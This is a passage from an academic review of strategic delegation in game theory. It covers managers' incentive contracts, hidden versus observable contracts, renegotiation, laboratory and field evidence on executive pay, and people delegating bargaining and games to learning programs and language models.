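| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 1/32, 1/64 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 1/50, 1/50 |

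If only one user reports a lower cost, that user gains because the other user's program cuts its output, but if both do, both lose. This is the same game as the owners' and governments', with profits multiplied by 14,400, so 1/36 becomes 400, 1/32 becomes 450 and 1/50 becomes 288.

Users can't report a cost below zero, whereas owners in the earlier example, with a unit cost of 10, wanted managers who acted as if it were −8. Those owners earned 648 each. Users with the same true cost would both report zero and earn 778 each, still less than the 900 they would earn by telling the truth. If the true costs are zero, both users tell the truth. The only other case in which honesty is an equilibrium in this type of market is when at least one firm would produce nothing under truthful reports. Kolumbus and Nisan also find that a low-cost user can sometimes gain in equilibrium by reporting a cost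 so low that the other firm leaves the market.

### When misreporting helps, and when honesty is best

Users can also escape a bad equilibrium by misreporting their payoffs to their programs. In the Temptation Game described earlier, Player 1's dominant strategy is to take the resource, so Player 2 controls access and each gets 1. Suppose Player 1 tells its program that refraining when Player 2 controls access is worth 10, when it is really worth 0. In the only equilibrium of the reported game, Player 1's program takes the resource half the time and Player 2's program controls access a tenth of the time. Player 1's true payoff rises to 2.3, while Player 2 still gets 1.

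Player 2 can now gain too, by understating the value of free access when Player 1 refrains. If Player 2 reports 1.1 instead of 2, Player 1's program takes only one time in eleven, and the players get about 1.9 and 1.7. More extreme reports bring both payoffs closer to 2, so there is no exact equilibrium, but the players can get close enough that neither would gain much by changing their report. Kolumbus and Nisan give a similar example, and prove that a player with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport whenever being able to commit to a move first would change the outcome, provided the range of possible reports is wide enough.

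In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving first doesn't help. If one user is honest, that user's program will learn to defect whatever the other program does, so the other user does best if their program defects too. Honesty by both users is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves both worse off than if their programs had cooperated.

Kolumbus and Nisan also study games like the penalty kick, in which the players want opposite things and the only equilibrium is mixed. A user can often gain by misreporting while the other is honest, but when both users' reports are in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. Honesty is an equilibrium only if the players' mixed strategies match, as they do when the kicker and goalkeeper both choose each side half the time.

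In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that people who bid through learning programs do have a reason to misreport this value to their programs. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than their true value, users do best to tell their programs the truth.

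These predictions depend on the programs reaching a predictable outcome. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves that, for any correlated equilibrium of a price-setting game between two firms, some regret-minimising programs converge to it. When a game has several such equilibria, users may therefore care which program they choose as well as what they report to it. In simulations in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), two types of program played a game with two equilibria, each better for a different player. The programs were more likely to settle on the equilibrium that favoured the user of one particular type. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice between these types made little difference.

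Restricting a program's options can have the same effect as misreporting. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. In the only equilibrium, both choose 1/2, and the first player gets 1/2. If the first player could choose only 1, the second player would respond with 3/4. The first player would then get 23/32, and the second would be no worse off.

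However, acting through a program doesn't always change the outcome. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies language models that advise many people who play a game once. When each model's payoff comes from users in a single role, the users' combined behaviour always matches an equilibrium of the original game, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma they would all defect.

### The common structure

Polo and Tedeschi show in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that managers' contracts, trade policy and Persson and Tabellini's model all fit the same framework. Each principal chooses her favourite outcome among those the other agent's response allows. If price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output, and each unit costs *c*, two firms whose owners reward sales each produce 2(*a* − *c*)/(5*b*). The formula gives outputs of 24 for both the managers and the subsidised exporters, and 1/5 for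 Kolumbus and Nisan's programs.

As with managers' contracts, a distorted goal works only if the other side can respond to it and the principal won't quietly reverse it. A government can announce a subsidy, and voters can elect a delegate in public. Users don't need to reveal what they report to their programs, because the programs respond to each other's moves, but they have to leave the reports unchanged while the programs learn. Unlike the other distortions, subsidies also transfer money to the agent, so exporters can profit while their countries lose.

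A subsidy or a reported cost, like a sales bonus, can't change how strongly the agent reacts to the rival, so these games often have only one equilibrium. Polo and Tedeschi prove that when contracts are unrestricted, almost any outcome that gives each principal at least what they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium.

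## Does the result survive if rivals cannot see the contract?

A contract can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows what it contains and believes it will stay in force. But Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that outsiders can't see most real contracts. In the Cournot market, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40, secrecy eliminates the owners' dilemma.

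Suppose neither owner's contract is public. The rival's manager will then make some quantity *q*₂ that doesn't depend on what the first owner writes. The first owner's profit is (60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, which is highest at:

*q*₁ = (60 − *q*₂)/2

A manager who maximises profit makes this amount, so an owner does best to reward profit alone, whatever she expects the rival to do. Rewarding sales as well would raise output above the best level without making the rival produce less. Both owners therefore reward only profit, each firm makes 20 units, and each owner earns 400 instead of the 288 they earn with public contracts.

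Secrecy removes only the loss that delegation added, so the owners still earn less than the 450 each they could get by restricting output together. Secrecy also removes the gain in markets where delegation raised owners' profits. In the price-setting market with profit and sales contracts, for example, each owner's profit falls from 1,157 back to 1,111.

### Katz's general argument

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether hidden contracts can ever work as commitments. Rivals can't react to terms they can't see, so a principal takes their behaviour as given and wants an agent who does whatever the principal would have done in person. If a contract can achieve this at no extra cost, each agent plays a best response under its principal's payoffs, and the agents' moves form a Nash equilibrium of the game the principals could have played themselves. If that game has only one equilibrium,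 delegation can't change the outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with secret contracts defect just as their principals would.

Katz's conclusion requires everyone to know that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, such as hidden effort, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Without these conditions, rivals may be able to predict a distortion they can't see.

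Suppose, as an invented example, that managers can pocket 6 from each unit sold unless the owner pays them 6 not to, and that they have no money to pay for their jobs in advance. Each owner then acts as if a unit cost 46. Each firm makes 18 units and the price is 64, so the owner earns 324 and the manager 108, for a total of 432. This is more than the 400 that an owner with a trustworthy manager would earn. Each owner can count on the other firm to produce less because both owners know that managers are expensive. If managers could pay for their jobs in advance, owners would recover the 6 per unit and each firm's output would return to 20.

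Koçkesen and Ok accept that Katz's result creates "severe difficulties" for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, in which managers choose at the same time. But they argue that the result has much more limited implications when one side moves first.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) describes situations in which hidden delegation helps a player who could also have played in person. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

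Koçkesen and Ok use a bargaining game to show how a hidden contract can matter. Proposer makes a low or a high offer, and Responder accepts or rejects it. If Responder accepts, a low offer gives Proposer 5 and Responder 1, and a high offer gives Proposer 1 and Responder 5. If Responder rejects, both get nothing. Responder would accept a low offer, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is that Proposer makes one. In another Nash equilibrium, Responder plans to reject a low offer, so Proposer makes a high one.

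Now suppose Responder can hire a delegate at a total cost of 1. Proposer can see the delegate but not the contract. A tough contract rewards the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract rewards the delegate for accepting either. The table lists Proposer's payoff first and deducts the delegate's cost from Responder's.

| | Low offer | High offer |
|---|---|---|
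| Responder answers in person | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Weak delegate | 5, 0 | 1, 4 |
| Tough delegate | 0, −1 | 1, 4 |

If Proposer believes the delegate is tough with probability at least 4/5, a high offer is best, and Responder gets 4 instead of 1. Responder then has no reason to switch secretly to a weak contract, because the two contracts lead to different results only after a low offer, which Proposer never makes. In the Cournot market, by contrast, a secret reward for sales would cost the owner money every time the manager acted on it.

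There is also an equilibrium in which Responder doesn't hire anyone, because Proposer would make a low offer to a delegate, believing the delegate too likely to be weak. Koçkesen and Ok consider this belief unreasonable. If Proposer expected a weak delegate, Responder would get 0 by hiring a weak delegate but 1 by answering in person, so a Proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should conclude that the delegate is tough. Game theorists call this forward induction: inferring what a player intends from an earlier choice that meant giving something up.

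They turn this reasoning into a formal test of equilibria for games in which only one player can delegate. Suppose the original game has a Nash equilibrium that this player prefers to the subgame-perfect outcome, and in which the other player's strategy is sensible at every point. Then, if hiring is cheap enough, the player delegates in every equilibrium that passes the test.

The result depends on the Proposer treating an unexpected delegate as a deliberate choice, because a Proposer who sees a mistake has no reason to offer more. Koçkesen and Ok concede that it isn't clear which interpretation is more plausible in general, but they favour the first for delegation because people rarely go to the trouble and expense of hiring someone by mistake. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that hidden delegation reduced responders' shares in an experiment. Koçkesen and Ok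 object that those responders couldn't choose to play in person, so proposers could infer nothing from seeing a delegate.

Their result helps sort the earlier examples. In the entry game, the incumbent gets 2 if the other firm stays out and 1 if they share the market. A manager with a secret reward for fighting could keep the other firm out without having to fight, so the incumbent's owner would gain if the manager cost less than 1. In the trust game, the agent would like to make a binding promise to honour the principal's trust. Secretly hiring an honest deputy wouldn't help, because the deputy would have to keep the promise and give up 5. The agent would do better to tell the deputy to abuse the trust, and the principal would foresee this.

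Hidden contracts can also help a firm that chooses its output second. In the Cournot market, a leader would normally make 30 units and the follower 15, earning their owners 450 and 225. The follower's owner could secretly reward a manager for driving the price down to 40 if the leader made more than 20 units. If the leader believed this, both firms would make 20 units and each owner would earn 400. With the public sales contract in Ludwick's model, the follower made 30 units against the leader's 20. A secret contract wouldn't achieve this, because when the leader makes 20 units, the follower's owner would rather make 20 too.

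A threat to react to some other quantity could work just as well, so the outcome is no longer unique. Predictions are even weaker when both sides can delegate. Koçkesen and Ok report that the possible results then include every Nash equilibrium payoff that gives each principal more than they could guarantee themselves. Some of these payoffs may be better for both principals than the subgame-perfect outcome.

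### Contracts that owners rewrite in secret

Publishing a contract isn't enough if the owner can secretly replace it, because rivals who expect this will ignore the announcement. For example, if only one owner rewards sales and the rival's manager has settled on 15 units, that owner could raise profit from 450 to 506 by secretly switching to rewarding only profit.

Renegotiation also undermines threats. If Proposer makes a low offer to a tough delegate, Responder would gain 1 by rewriting the contract so that the delegate accepts. The threat therefore works only if rewriting the contract costs at least 1 or there isn't time to do it. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if a principal and an agent have the same information and can renegotiate freely at any point, neither a public nor a hidden contract has any commitment power.

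The conclusion may change if the agent knows something that the principal doesn't. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard showed in 1995 that an announced contract can then still have some effect, even if the parties can renegotiate it before the game begins. This is probably because the principal doesn't know how much the agent would accept to give up the contract, which makes replacing it expensive. Polo and Tedeschi note that an earlier version of this result relied on specific assumptions about how rivals' actions affect each other and the principals.

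Polo and Tedeschi show that a commitment can survive even when principal and agent have the same information, if secret payments waste some money and larger payments waste more. Suppose each owner in the Cournot market has announced the usual contract, under which both firms make 24 units. An owner who secretly reduced output by *x* units would gain 12*x* − *x*².

To rule this out, the owner could add a fine of 240 for each unit the manager produces below what the contract requires, given the rival's output. To get the manager to produce less, the owner would then have to secretly reimburse the fine. If a secret payment of $1 costs the owner $1.05, reimbursement would waste 12 per unit, which is more than the owner could gain. Even a very small waste per dollar would be enough if the fine were large enough, but the manager would need enough money or salary at stake for the fine to be credible.

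### Contracts that rivals can partly see

The dilemma weakens gradually as rivals become less likely to see the contract. Suppose each manager has a 50% chance of learning the other's contract, and neither knows whether the other has learned theirs. For every extra unit that the first owner's contract leads the first manager to make, an informed rival makes half a unit less, so the rival cuts output by a quarter of a unit on average. Each owner then rewards sales less than with public contracts, both firms make about 21.8 units, and each owner earns 357. With a 10% chance, each earns 393.

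The result is less simple if rivals always receive information about the contract but that information is occasionally wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors eliminate the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game much like Bagwell's example.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
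|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's move, it yields when the leader expands and resists otherwise, so the leader expands and gets 4.80. If the follower can't see the move, holding back is the leader's dominant strategy, and the leader gets 3.20.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to expand, the follower would treat any contrary signal as an error and yield anyway. But the leader could then hold back and get close to 6.40. Certain expansion therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one without commitment.

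Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In one mixed equilibrium, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower always yields to a signal of expansion. A signal that the leader held back is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is willing to randomise, and yields to it about 49% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

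The equilibrium without commitment still exists, along with another mixed equilibrium close to it. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a selection method that yields the equilibrium in which the leader almost always expands. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of the reply to more players. It shows that when observation is slightly noisy, almost all games of this type still have an equilibrium close to at least one of the subgame-perfect outcomes under perfect observation.

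Huck and Müller's evidence favours van Damme and Hurkens. In each version of the experiment, 20 students led and 20 followed for five rounds, with a new opponent every time. When signals were wrong 1% of the time, the number of leaders who expanded rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When signals were wrong 10% of the time, it rose from 7 to 14. The students knew the error rate and learned after each round what their opponent had actually done, whereas firms may not be able to find out what a rival's contract actually was.

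A small cost of observing the leader's action may undermine commitment more than a small chance of observing it incorrectly. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, when a follower has to pay even a little to observe the action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who is already sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, and without that check the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where players occasionally make mistakes but are less likely to make those that reduce their payoffs more.

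### Would owners choose to keep contracts secret?

If owners can choose whether to publish their contracts, the dilemma may return. Suppose each owner in the Cournot market first adopts a policy of secrecy or disclosure, and disclosed contracts are accurate and binding. An owner who keeps the contract secret does best with plain profit incentives, and everyone knows this. An owner who discloses can therefore treat a secretive rival as one who doesn't delegate, so the payoffs are the same as in the original choice between delegating and not delegating.

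Disclosing the contract is each owner's dominant strategy, although both would prefer that neither disclosed. Disclosure remains dominant if publishing a contract costs each owner less than 50. Similarly, Bagnoli and Watts report that Hughes and Williams (2008) found that firms voluntarily disclose their managers' contracts if doing so is free or cheap enough.

Voluntary disclosure doesn't always create a dilemma. In the price-setting market, an owner gains about 5 by disclosing a contract that penalises sales, and both owners earn more when both disclose. Bagnoli and Watts also report that when contracts are public and can depend on every firm's profit, owners may be able to sustain collusive outcomes, which could make disclosure attractive to all of them. In a related study, Petrakis and Skartados (2019) find that whether suppliers and retailers disclose their contract terms depends on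 how the retailers compete and how the supplying industry is organised, but not on how different the products are or who has more bargaining power.

These models show that owners can have a private incentive to disclose their contracts, and in the Cournot example, acting on it leaves both owners worse off. The models leave open whether disclosure would be credible in practice, since rivals would still have to rule out a secret side agreement.

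A legal duty to disclose could make announcements more believable, but owners might not welcome it. *Bargaining over managerial contracts in delegation games* notes that corporate governance codes require firms to disclose managers' pay to protect shareholders. Yet in the Cournot example, credible disclosure would benefit customers at shareholders' expense. There is some evidence that firms respond this way, since Bloomfield finds that large quantity-setting firms adopted revenue-based pay after a disclosure mandate.

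## What happens when people and firms actually delegate?

Rewarding a manager for sales helps an owner only if the rival's manager responds by producing less. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the experimenter sets the contracts and lets everyone see them. Field data show whether firms behave the same way when far more money is at stake, but they leave more room for other explanations.

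### Owners who wouldn't reward sales

For *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (2004), Huck, Müller and Normann recruited 72 students in Berlin, half to play owners and half to play managers. Pairs of firms competed in a market equivalent to the earlier Cournot example, in which each unit earns a margin of 60 minus total output. Each owner chose between a plain contract, which rewarded the manager for profit alone, and a sales contract, which added the equilibrium bonus of 12 per unit. Both owners and both managers saw both firms' contracts, and then each manager chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

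The experimenters tried to ensure that owners wouldn't choose the sales contract because of how much it paid managers. Managers' pay didn't come out of owners' profits, and the sales contract deducted pay from managers who made fewer than 22 units so that it wasn't more generous on average.

Huck and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment with 24 students each. Each owner kept the same manager for 15 rounds, called years. In the first two versions, managers chose output four times a year. The same two firms faced each other throughout in one, while each firm met a new rival every year in the other. When the results with new rivals didn't fit the theory, the experimenters added a third version to test it under the most favorable conditions. Firms again met a new rival every year, but managers chose output only once a year.

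If managers had behaved as predicted, the sales contract would have been each owner's dominant strategy. But owners chose it only 18% of the time when they kept the same rival, 16% with a new rival and four decisions a year, and 27% with a new rival and one decision. The table gives the average profit per owner and shows why owners had little reason to choose it.

| | Both plain | Sales against plain | Plain against sales | Both sales |
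|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 400 | 450 | 260 | 290 |
| Same rival | 416 | 293 | 272 | 253 |
| New rival, four decisions | 414 | 332 | 295 | 265 |
| New rival, one decision | 358 | 343 | 259 | 238 |

In theory, an owner whose rival uses the plain contract gains 50 by switching to the sales contract. In the experiment, the same switch lost the owner 123, 82 or 15, depending on the version. Switching also lost money against a rival who used the sales contract, so the plain contract was the dominant strategy in all three versions and the owners didn't face a dilemma.

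When only one manager had the sales contract, the managers' choices narrowed the output gap that the contract should have created. The manager with the contract should have made 28 units and the other 16. With the same rival throughout, they made 24.3 and 23.0 on average. With a new rival each year, they made 23.9 and 21.5 if they chose output four times a year, and 26.3 and 20.6 if they chose once.

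Managers with plain contracts lost money by refusing to give way, but their rivals lost more. If the rival makes 28 units, a manager who makes 24 instead of 16 lowers their own firm's profit from 256 to 192 and the rival's from 448 to 224. Huck and colleagues interpret this as punishment of the aggressive firm, citing theories in which people will give up money to avoid falling behind others in earnings.

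### Fairness, learning or misunderstanding?

Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because managers with matching contracts came close to the predicted outputs. Two managers with plain contracts made between 37 and 42 units in total, against a predicted 40. Two with sales contracts made between 48 and 51, against a predicted 48, although this pairing occurred only 13 times. The predictions were wrong mainly when the contracts put one manager at a disadvantage.

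Most of the managers' resistance doesn't seem to depend on a continuing relationship with the rival, which favours fairness as the explanation. Managers resisted even when they faced a new, anonymous rival each year and chose output only once. Against a rival making 26.3 units, a manager on the plain contract would have earned the most by making about 17, but these managers averaged 20.6, about 4 units more. When managers faced the same rival throughout, the gap was about 5 units. Part of the resistance may be strategic, since a manager who will meet the same rival again might resist to make aggression unprofitable next time.

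The owners learned from experience. In the first year, before they had seen how any manager would respond, 28 of the 36 owners chose the plain contract. Some may simply have wanted to cooperate. But cooperation usually declines with experience in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, whereas here owners used the sales contract less over time in both versions with four decisions a year. With a new rival each year, all 12 owners chose the plain contract in each of the last five years. Huck and colleagues compare their results with Prisoner's Dilemma experiments from 1996, in which people cooperated 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% with a fixed partner. Owners chose the plain contract far more often, probably because it earned them more.

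With one decision a year, owners didn't move towards the plain contract. This is what one would expect if they were learning from their profits, because switching to the sales contract reduced an owner's profit by only 15. The result in this version was also fragile. If the disadvantaged managers had made 20 units instead of 20.6, an owner facing a rival with a plain contract would have earned about as much from either contract. Slightly lower output could have restored the incentive to reward sales.

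The experiment also made resentment more likely than it might be in a real industry. The two firms were identical, so only a sales contract could make one do better than the other. Huck and colleagues suggest that the theory might work better when firms have unequal costs, because some inequality is then unavoidable.

Another way to test the role of resentment is to replace the managers with programs. Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied a market with a private owner who wanted profit and a public owner who wanted to maximise the welfare of everyone in the market. When the manager was a program that maximised its reward, both kinds of owner rewarded sales about as much as predicted, though not under all conditions. Such a program doesn't punish out of resentment, so this fits the explanation that human managers' reactions kept owners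 from rewarding sales in Berlin.

The type of contract may matter too. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, contrast the Berlin results with a 2016 experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, which gave the theory more support. In that experiment, owners did make their managers more aggressive, by paying them less when the competitor earned more. The two results are compatible because a bonus for sales and a penalty for the rival's profit create different incentives.

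### Bargaining through a delegate

Fairness can also help a principal who delegates. In the ultimatum game, a version of the earlier bargaining game between Proposer and Responder, the proposer can suggest any division of a sum of money. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they then get nothing, so proposers who want a deal have to offer more.

Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether delegation was required or optional. The delegate didn't give the proposer any new power to commit, because the responder always sees the offer before answering and the proposer could have made the same offer in person. According to Huck and colleagues, responders may have been less willing to punish the proposer because rejecting the offer would also have hurt the delegate.

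Blame may also shift from the principal to the delegate. In a 2012 experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, people punished a principal less for an unkind decision if the principal had delegated it, even though everyone understood that avoiding punishment was a reason to delegate. The standard model omits this benefit because nobody in it would give up money to punish anyone.

Hidden delegation reduced responders' shares. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to proposers expecting a responder's delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. One reading is that a responder who answers in person already has a believable threat to reject, because people know that unfair offers make others angry. Hiring a stranger to answer may give up that threat.

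In theory, a visible contract could restore the threat by paying the delegate to reject low offers. But a delegate who will reject them can also cause bargaining to fail, so we can't judge from the shares in completed deals alone whether delegation was worthwhile. Suppose two people who bargain in person over 10 split it equally and agree 95% of the time, so each gets 4.75 on average. If one of them instead uses a tough delegate who gets 6 in each deal but reaches a deal only 75% of the time, that person's average falls to 4.5 despite the larger share, and the other side's falls to 3.

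The best evidence that such failures matter comes from *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000). Schotter and his coauthors note that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory waste very little, while bargaining outside it often breaks down. They also note that bargainers outside the laboratory are usually agents. When they had agents bargain in an experiment, inefficiency rose substantially.

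This fits the earlier example in which two countries sent delegates who valued a shared project so little that they rejected it. It is also a worse kind of inefficiency than the one in the Cournot market, where customers gain more than the owners lose when both owners reward sales. When bargaining over a fixed sum breaks down, usually nobody gains.

### Executive pay before and after a disclosure rule

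Companies sometimes pay managers for things other than profit. Ritz looked at large American companies' 2004 shareholder reports and found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all based executives' pay partly on market share. General Motors described its targets as "very aggressive". In June 2005 it gave buyers an average discount of $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota, and several carmakers were making little or no operating profit.

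This looks like the owners' dilemma, but Ritz acknowledges that the evidence is selective. None of the companies he examined paid managers for relative profit, although some models predict that owners would prefer to. A board might also reward market share for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as believing that larger firms will be more profitable later. To distinguish these motives, we would need to know whether companies write different contracts when their rivals can read them.

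A change in American disclosure rules made this comparison possible by requiring listed companies to publish details of how they paid their top executives. The requirement took effect in 2006 for companies whose financial year ended in December and in 2007 for the rest. Few companies had published such details voluntarily, and rivals had little reason to trust those that did.

Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, used this change to test the theory. If owners reward revenue to make rivals retreat, more of them should do so once rivals can read the contract. This increase should appear in industries where outputs are strategic substitutes, mainly among firms large enough to influence their rivals, but not where firms' actions are strategic complements.

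The results followed this pattern. In industries with strategic substitutes, about 15% of firms had rewarded their chief executives for revenue before the rule. Roughly another 10% started doing so in the first year they had to comply. More than 15% of firms with above-median market shares started, compared with less than 7% of the others. The increase came in 2006 for companies the rule covered that year and in 2007 for those it covered later. Bloomfield found no similar change in industries with strategic complements.

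The study also provides evidence about how rivals respond, which was the weak point in the Berlin experiment. When a firm started to reward revenue, its production costs rose by 5%, which suggests that its chief executive expanded output. Costs rose this way both before and after the rule, as expected, since executives always know their own contracts. But the rivals' behaviour depended on disclosure. After the rule, in industries with strategic substitutes, a firm's production costs were 2.6% lower when its rivals' use of revenue-based pay was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between firms). Bloomfield found no such link before the rule.

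The main alternative explanation is that revenue-based pay solves an ordinary problem between owners and executives. If costs fluctuate for reasons a chief executive can't control, paying for revenue instead of profit spares the executive that risk. But a rule that lets competitors read contracts has no obvious effect on how unpredictable costs are. Bloomfield compares each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms, and accounts for changes that affected all firms in the same year. He also finds no sign that executives at large firms in the relevant industries bore less risk after the rule.

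The rule may instead have only revealed existing pay practices, or boards may have started to copy each other once they could see what others did. Either should also have affected small firms, industries with strategic complements and the use of other common performance measures. Bloomfield found no significant change in the use of earnings or cash flow as a basis for pay. These comparisons make the strategic explanation more convincing, though they can't rule out another cause that affected revenue-based pay at large firms in the same industries and years.

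The classification of industries is weaker, because nobody can directly observe how a firm would react to a rival's move. Bloomfield's main measure estimates how a rival's aggressiveness affects the profit from a firm's own expansion. He also uses measures based on how easily firms can adjust production and how similar their products are. The evidence on rivals' responses is also weaker than the evidence on contracts, since it relies on associations between pay and production costs.

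Even if Bloomfield's interpretation is right, the contracts only partly fit the theory. About three quarters of firms in industries with strategic substitutes didn't reward revenue, whereas in Fershtman and Judd's model every owner does. Some of these firms may have too little influence over their rivals for rewarding revenue to be worthwhile. The results also concern pay and production, so they don't show whether owners ended up worse off.

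### Why firms might retreat when students don't

The students who played managers in Berlin punished an aggressive rival, while the firms in Bloomfield's data seem to have accommodated one. Several differences could explain this. The students played for about 38 Deutsche marks in the longer versions, so acting on a sense of unfairness cost them very little. An executive who gave up profit to punish a competitor would have to justify it to a board. Firms can also learn over years, and they usually differ in size and cost, so their managers may not regard a rival's higher profit as unfair. Large firms accounted for most of the change in contracts, which is consistent with Huck and colleagues' suggestion that the theory would predict behavior better when firms are unequal.

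Selection may also matter. The experiment measured what happened whenever an owner tried a sales contract, including when it was a mistake. Real owners may avoid such contracts in industries where rivals would fight back, so the firms that use them are probably those for which the theory works best. The field evidence therefore doesn't refute the laboratory result. Owners seem to respond to what their rivals will do, and rivals give way in some settings but not others.

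### Programs as delegates

Delegating to a program can change people's behaviour because they often have to decide in advance what it will do. In experiments that Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published in 2019, people faced a social dilemma, a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma that can have more than two players. Those who programmed a self-driving car to act for them cooperated more than those who made the decisions as drivers. The researchers found that programming the car made the immediate selfish reward less prominent to them.

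Perfectly loyal agents are predicted to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, just as their principals would. The programs followed their instructions, but people gave more cooperative instructions than their own behaviour would have suggested. A principal's preferences may therefore depend partly on whether the principal is acting directly or instructing an agent.

Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022 for groups that had to contribute enough money to avoid a likely collective loss. Cooperation and success increased when participants delegated to programs, even though people wrongly expected programs to contribute less than humans. The researchers suggest that a program can act as a commitment, because its user can't give in to temptation or react to a feeling of betrayal halfway through. But unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, success can be an equilibrium in this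 game, because each member may do best to supply the rest if the others have contributed almost enough. Delegation may have helped these groups reach a good equilibrium that already existed.

In both experiments, people controlled how their program would act. Neither tested whether users would misstate their goals to their own program to influence someone else's program, which is the behaviour Kolumbus and Nisan analyse. The gains in cooperation therefore don't show that delegation would remain beneficial once users learned to exploit each other's programs.

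Language models give people less precise control, since users can describe what they want without specifying what the model should do in each situation. They also make it harder to tell whether a change in results comes from delegation or from the model's skill. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) addresses this with a bargaining experiment in which 243 people used the same model in different roles. As an advisor it recommended moves, as a coach it commented on the user's own ideas, and as a delegate it acted by itself. The model does better than people at this game, so comparing delegates only with unaided people would confuse the benefit of good advice with the effect of giving up control.

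A test by the AI company Anthropic raises a different concern, which is whether people would learn to delegate well. In Project Deal, language models negotiated purchases and sales in a marketplace for the company's employees. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* reports that the two models it compared performed differently, and that users didn't notice when they got poorer results. The owners in Berlin saw their profits after every decision and could abandon a contract that lost them money, but someone who sees only the deal their own agent made may never find out that a different agent, or different instructions, would have got a better one. Bargaining over a sale isn't a social dilemma, so the test doesn't show whether such models would cooperate when defecting is dominant.

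## Can principals commit their way out?

When firms choose quantities, owners who can only mix profit and sales in their managers' pay end up in a dilemma. A wider choice of contracts could let them avoid this. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone can see the agents' contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game.

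### Contracts with a target

*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes the contract behind this theorem. The agent's pay rises with the principal's payoff until that payoff reaches the level it would have if the principals maximised their joint payoff.

In the original Cournot market, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40, the two owners can earn at most 900 together. They do so when each makes 15 units and earns 450. Suppose each owner pays her manager a small share of profit up to 450 and nothing beyond that.

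If the second firm makes 15 units, the first firm earns 450 by making 15, 506 by making 22.5, and 450 by making 30. A manager who maximised profit would choose 22.5, but this manager gets the same pay for any output from 15 to 30 and has no reason to make more than 15. The second manager is in the same position, so 15 units each is an equilibrium between the managers.

Neither owner can gain by changing her contract. If the first owner orders 16 units instead, the price falls, so the second manager has to make at least 16.2 units to keep profit at 450, and the first owner gets at most 445. Whenever the second firm still earns 450, at most 450 of the 900 is left for the first owner. If she expands so far that the second manager can't reach 450, he maximises profit, and she again gets at most 450.

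A contract that only mixes profit and sales can't produce this response, because whatever the weights, the manager makes half a unit less for each extra unit the rival makes. Both owners could penalise sales so that each firm made 15 units, but either owner could then gain by rewarding sales instead. Her firm would make 37.5 units, the rival would cut its output to 3.75, and she would earn 703. The target contract works because the rival's manager responds by raising output instead of cutting it.

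Uniqueness in the theorem depends on how managers choose between equilibria and which contracts owners can use. In this example, the two target contracts also allow an equilibrium in which both managers make 20 units, because neither can then reach 450 or do better than 400. Both managers would earn more at 15 units each, so that outcome is the only one if they always choose the equilibrium they both prefer. The old equilibrium also survives if owners can still choose sales contracts, because an owner whose rival uses the standard sales contract can't earn more than 288 with any contract.

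Merzoni objects that target contracts would fail under moral hazard, because they pay the agent the same for a wide range of actions. If the first manager slightly preferred running a larger firm, he could make 30 units without losing any pay, and the other owner's profit would fall to 225.

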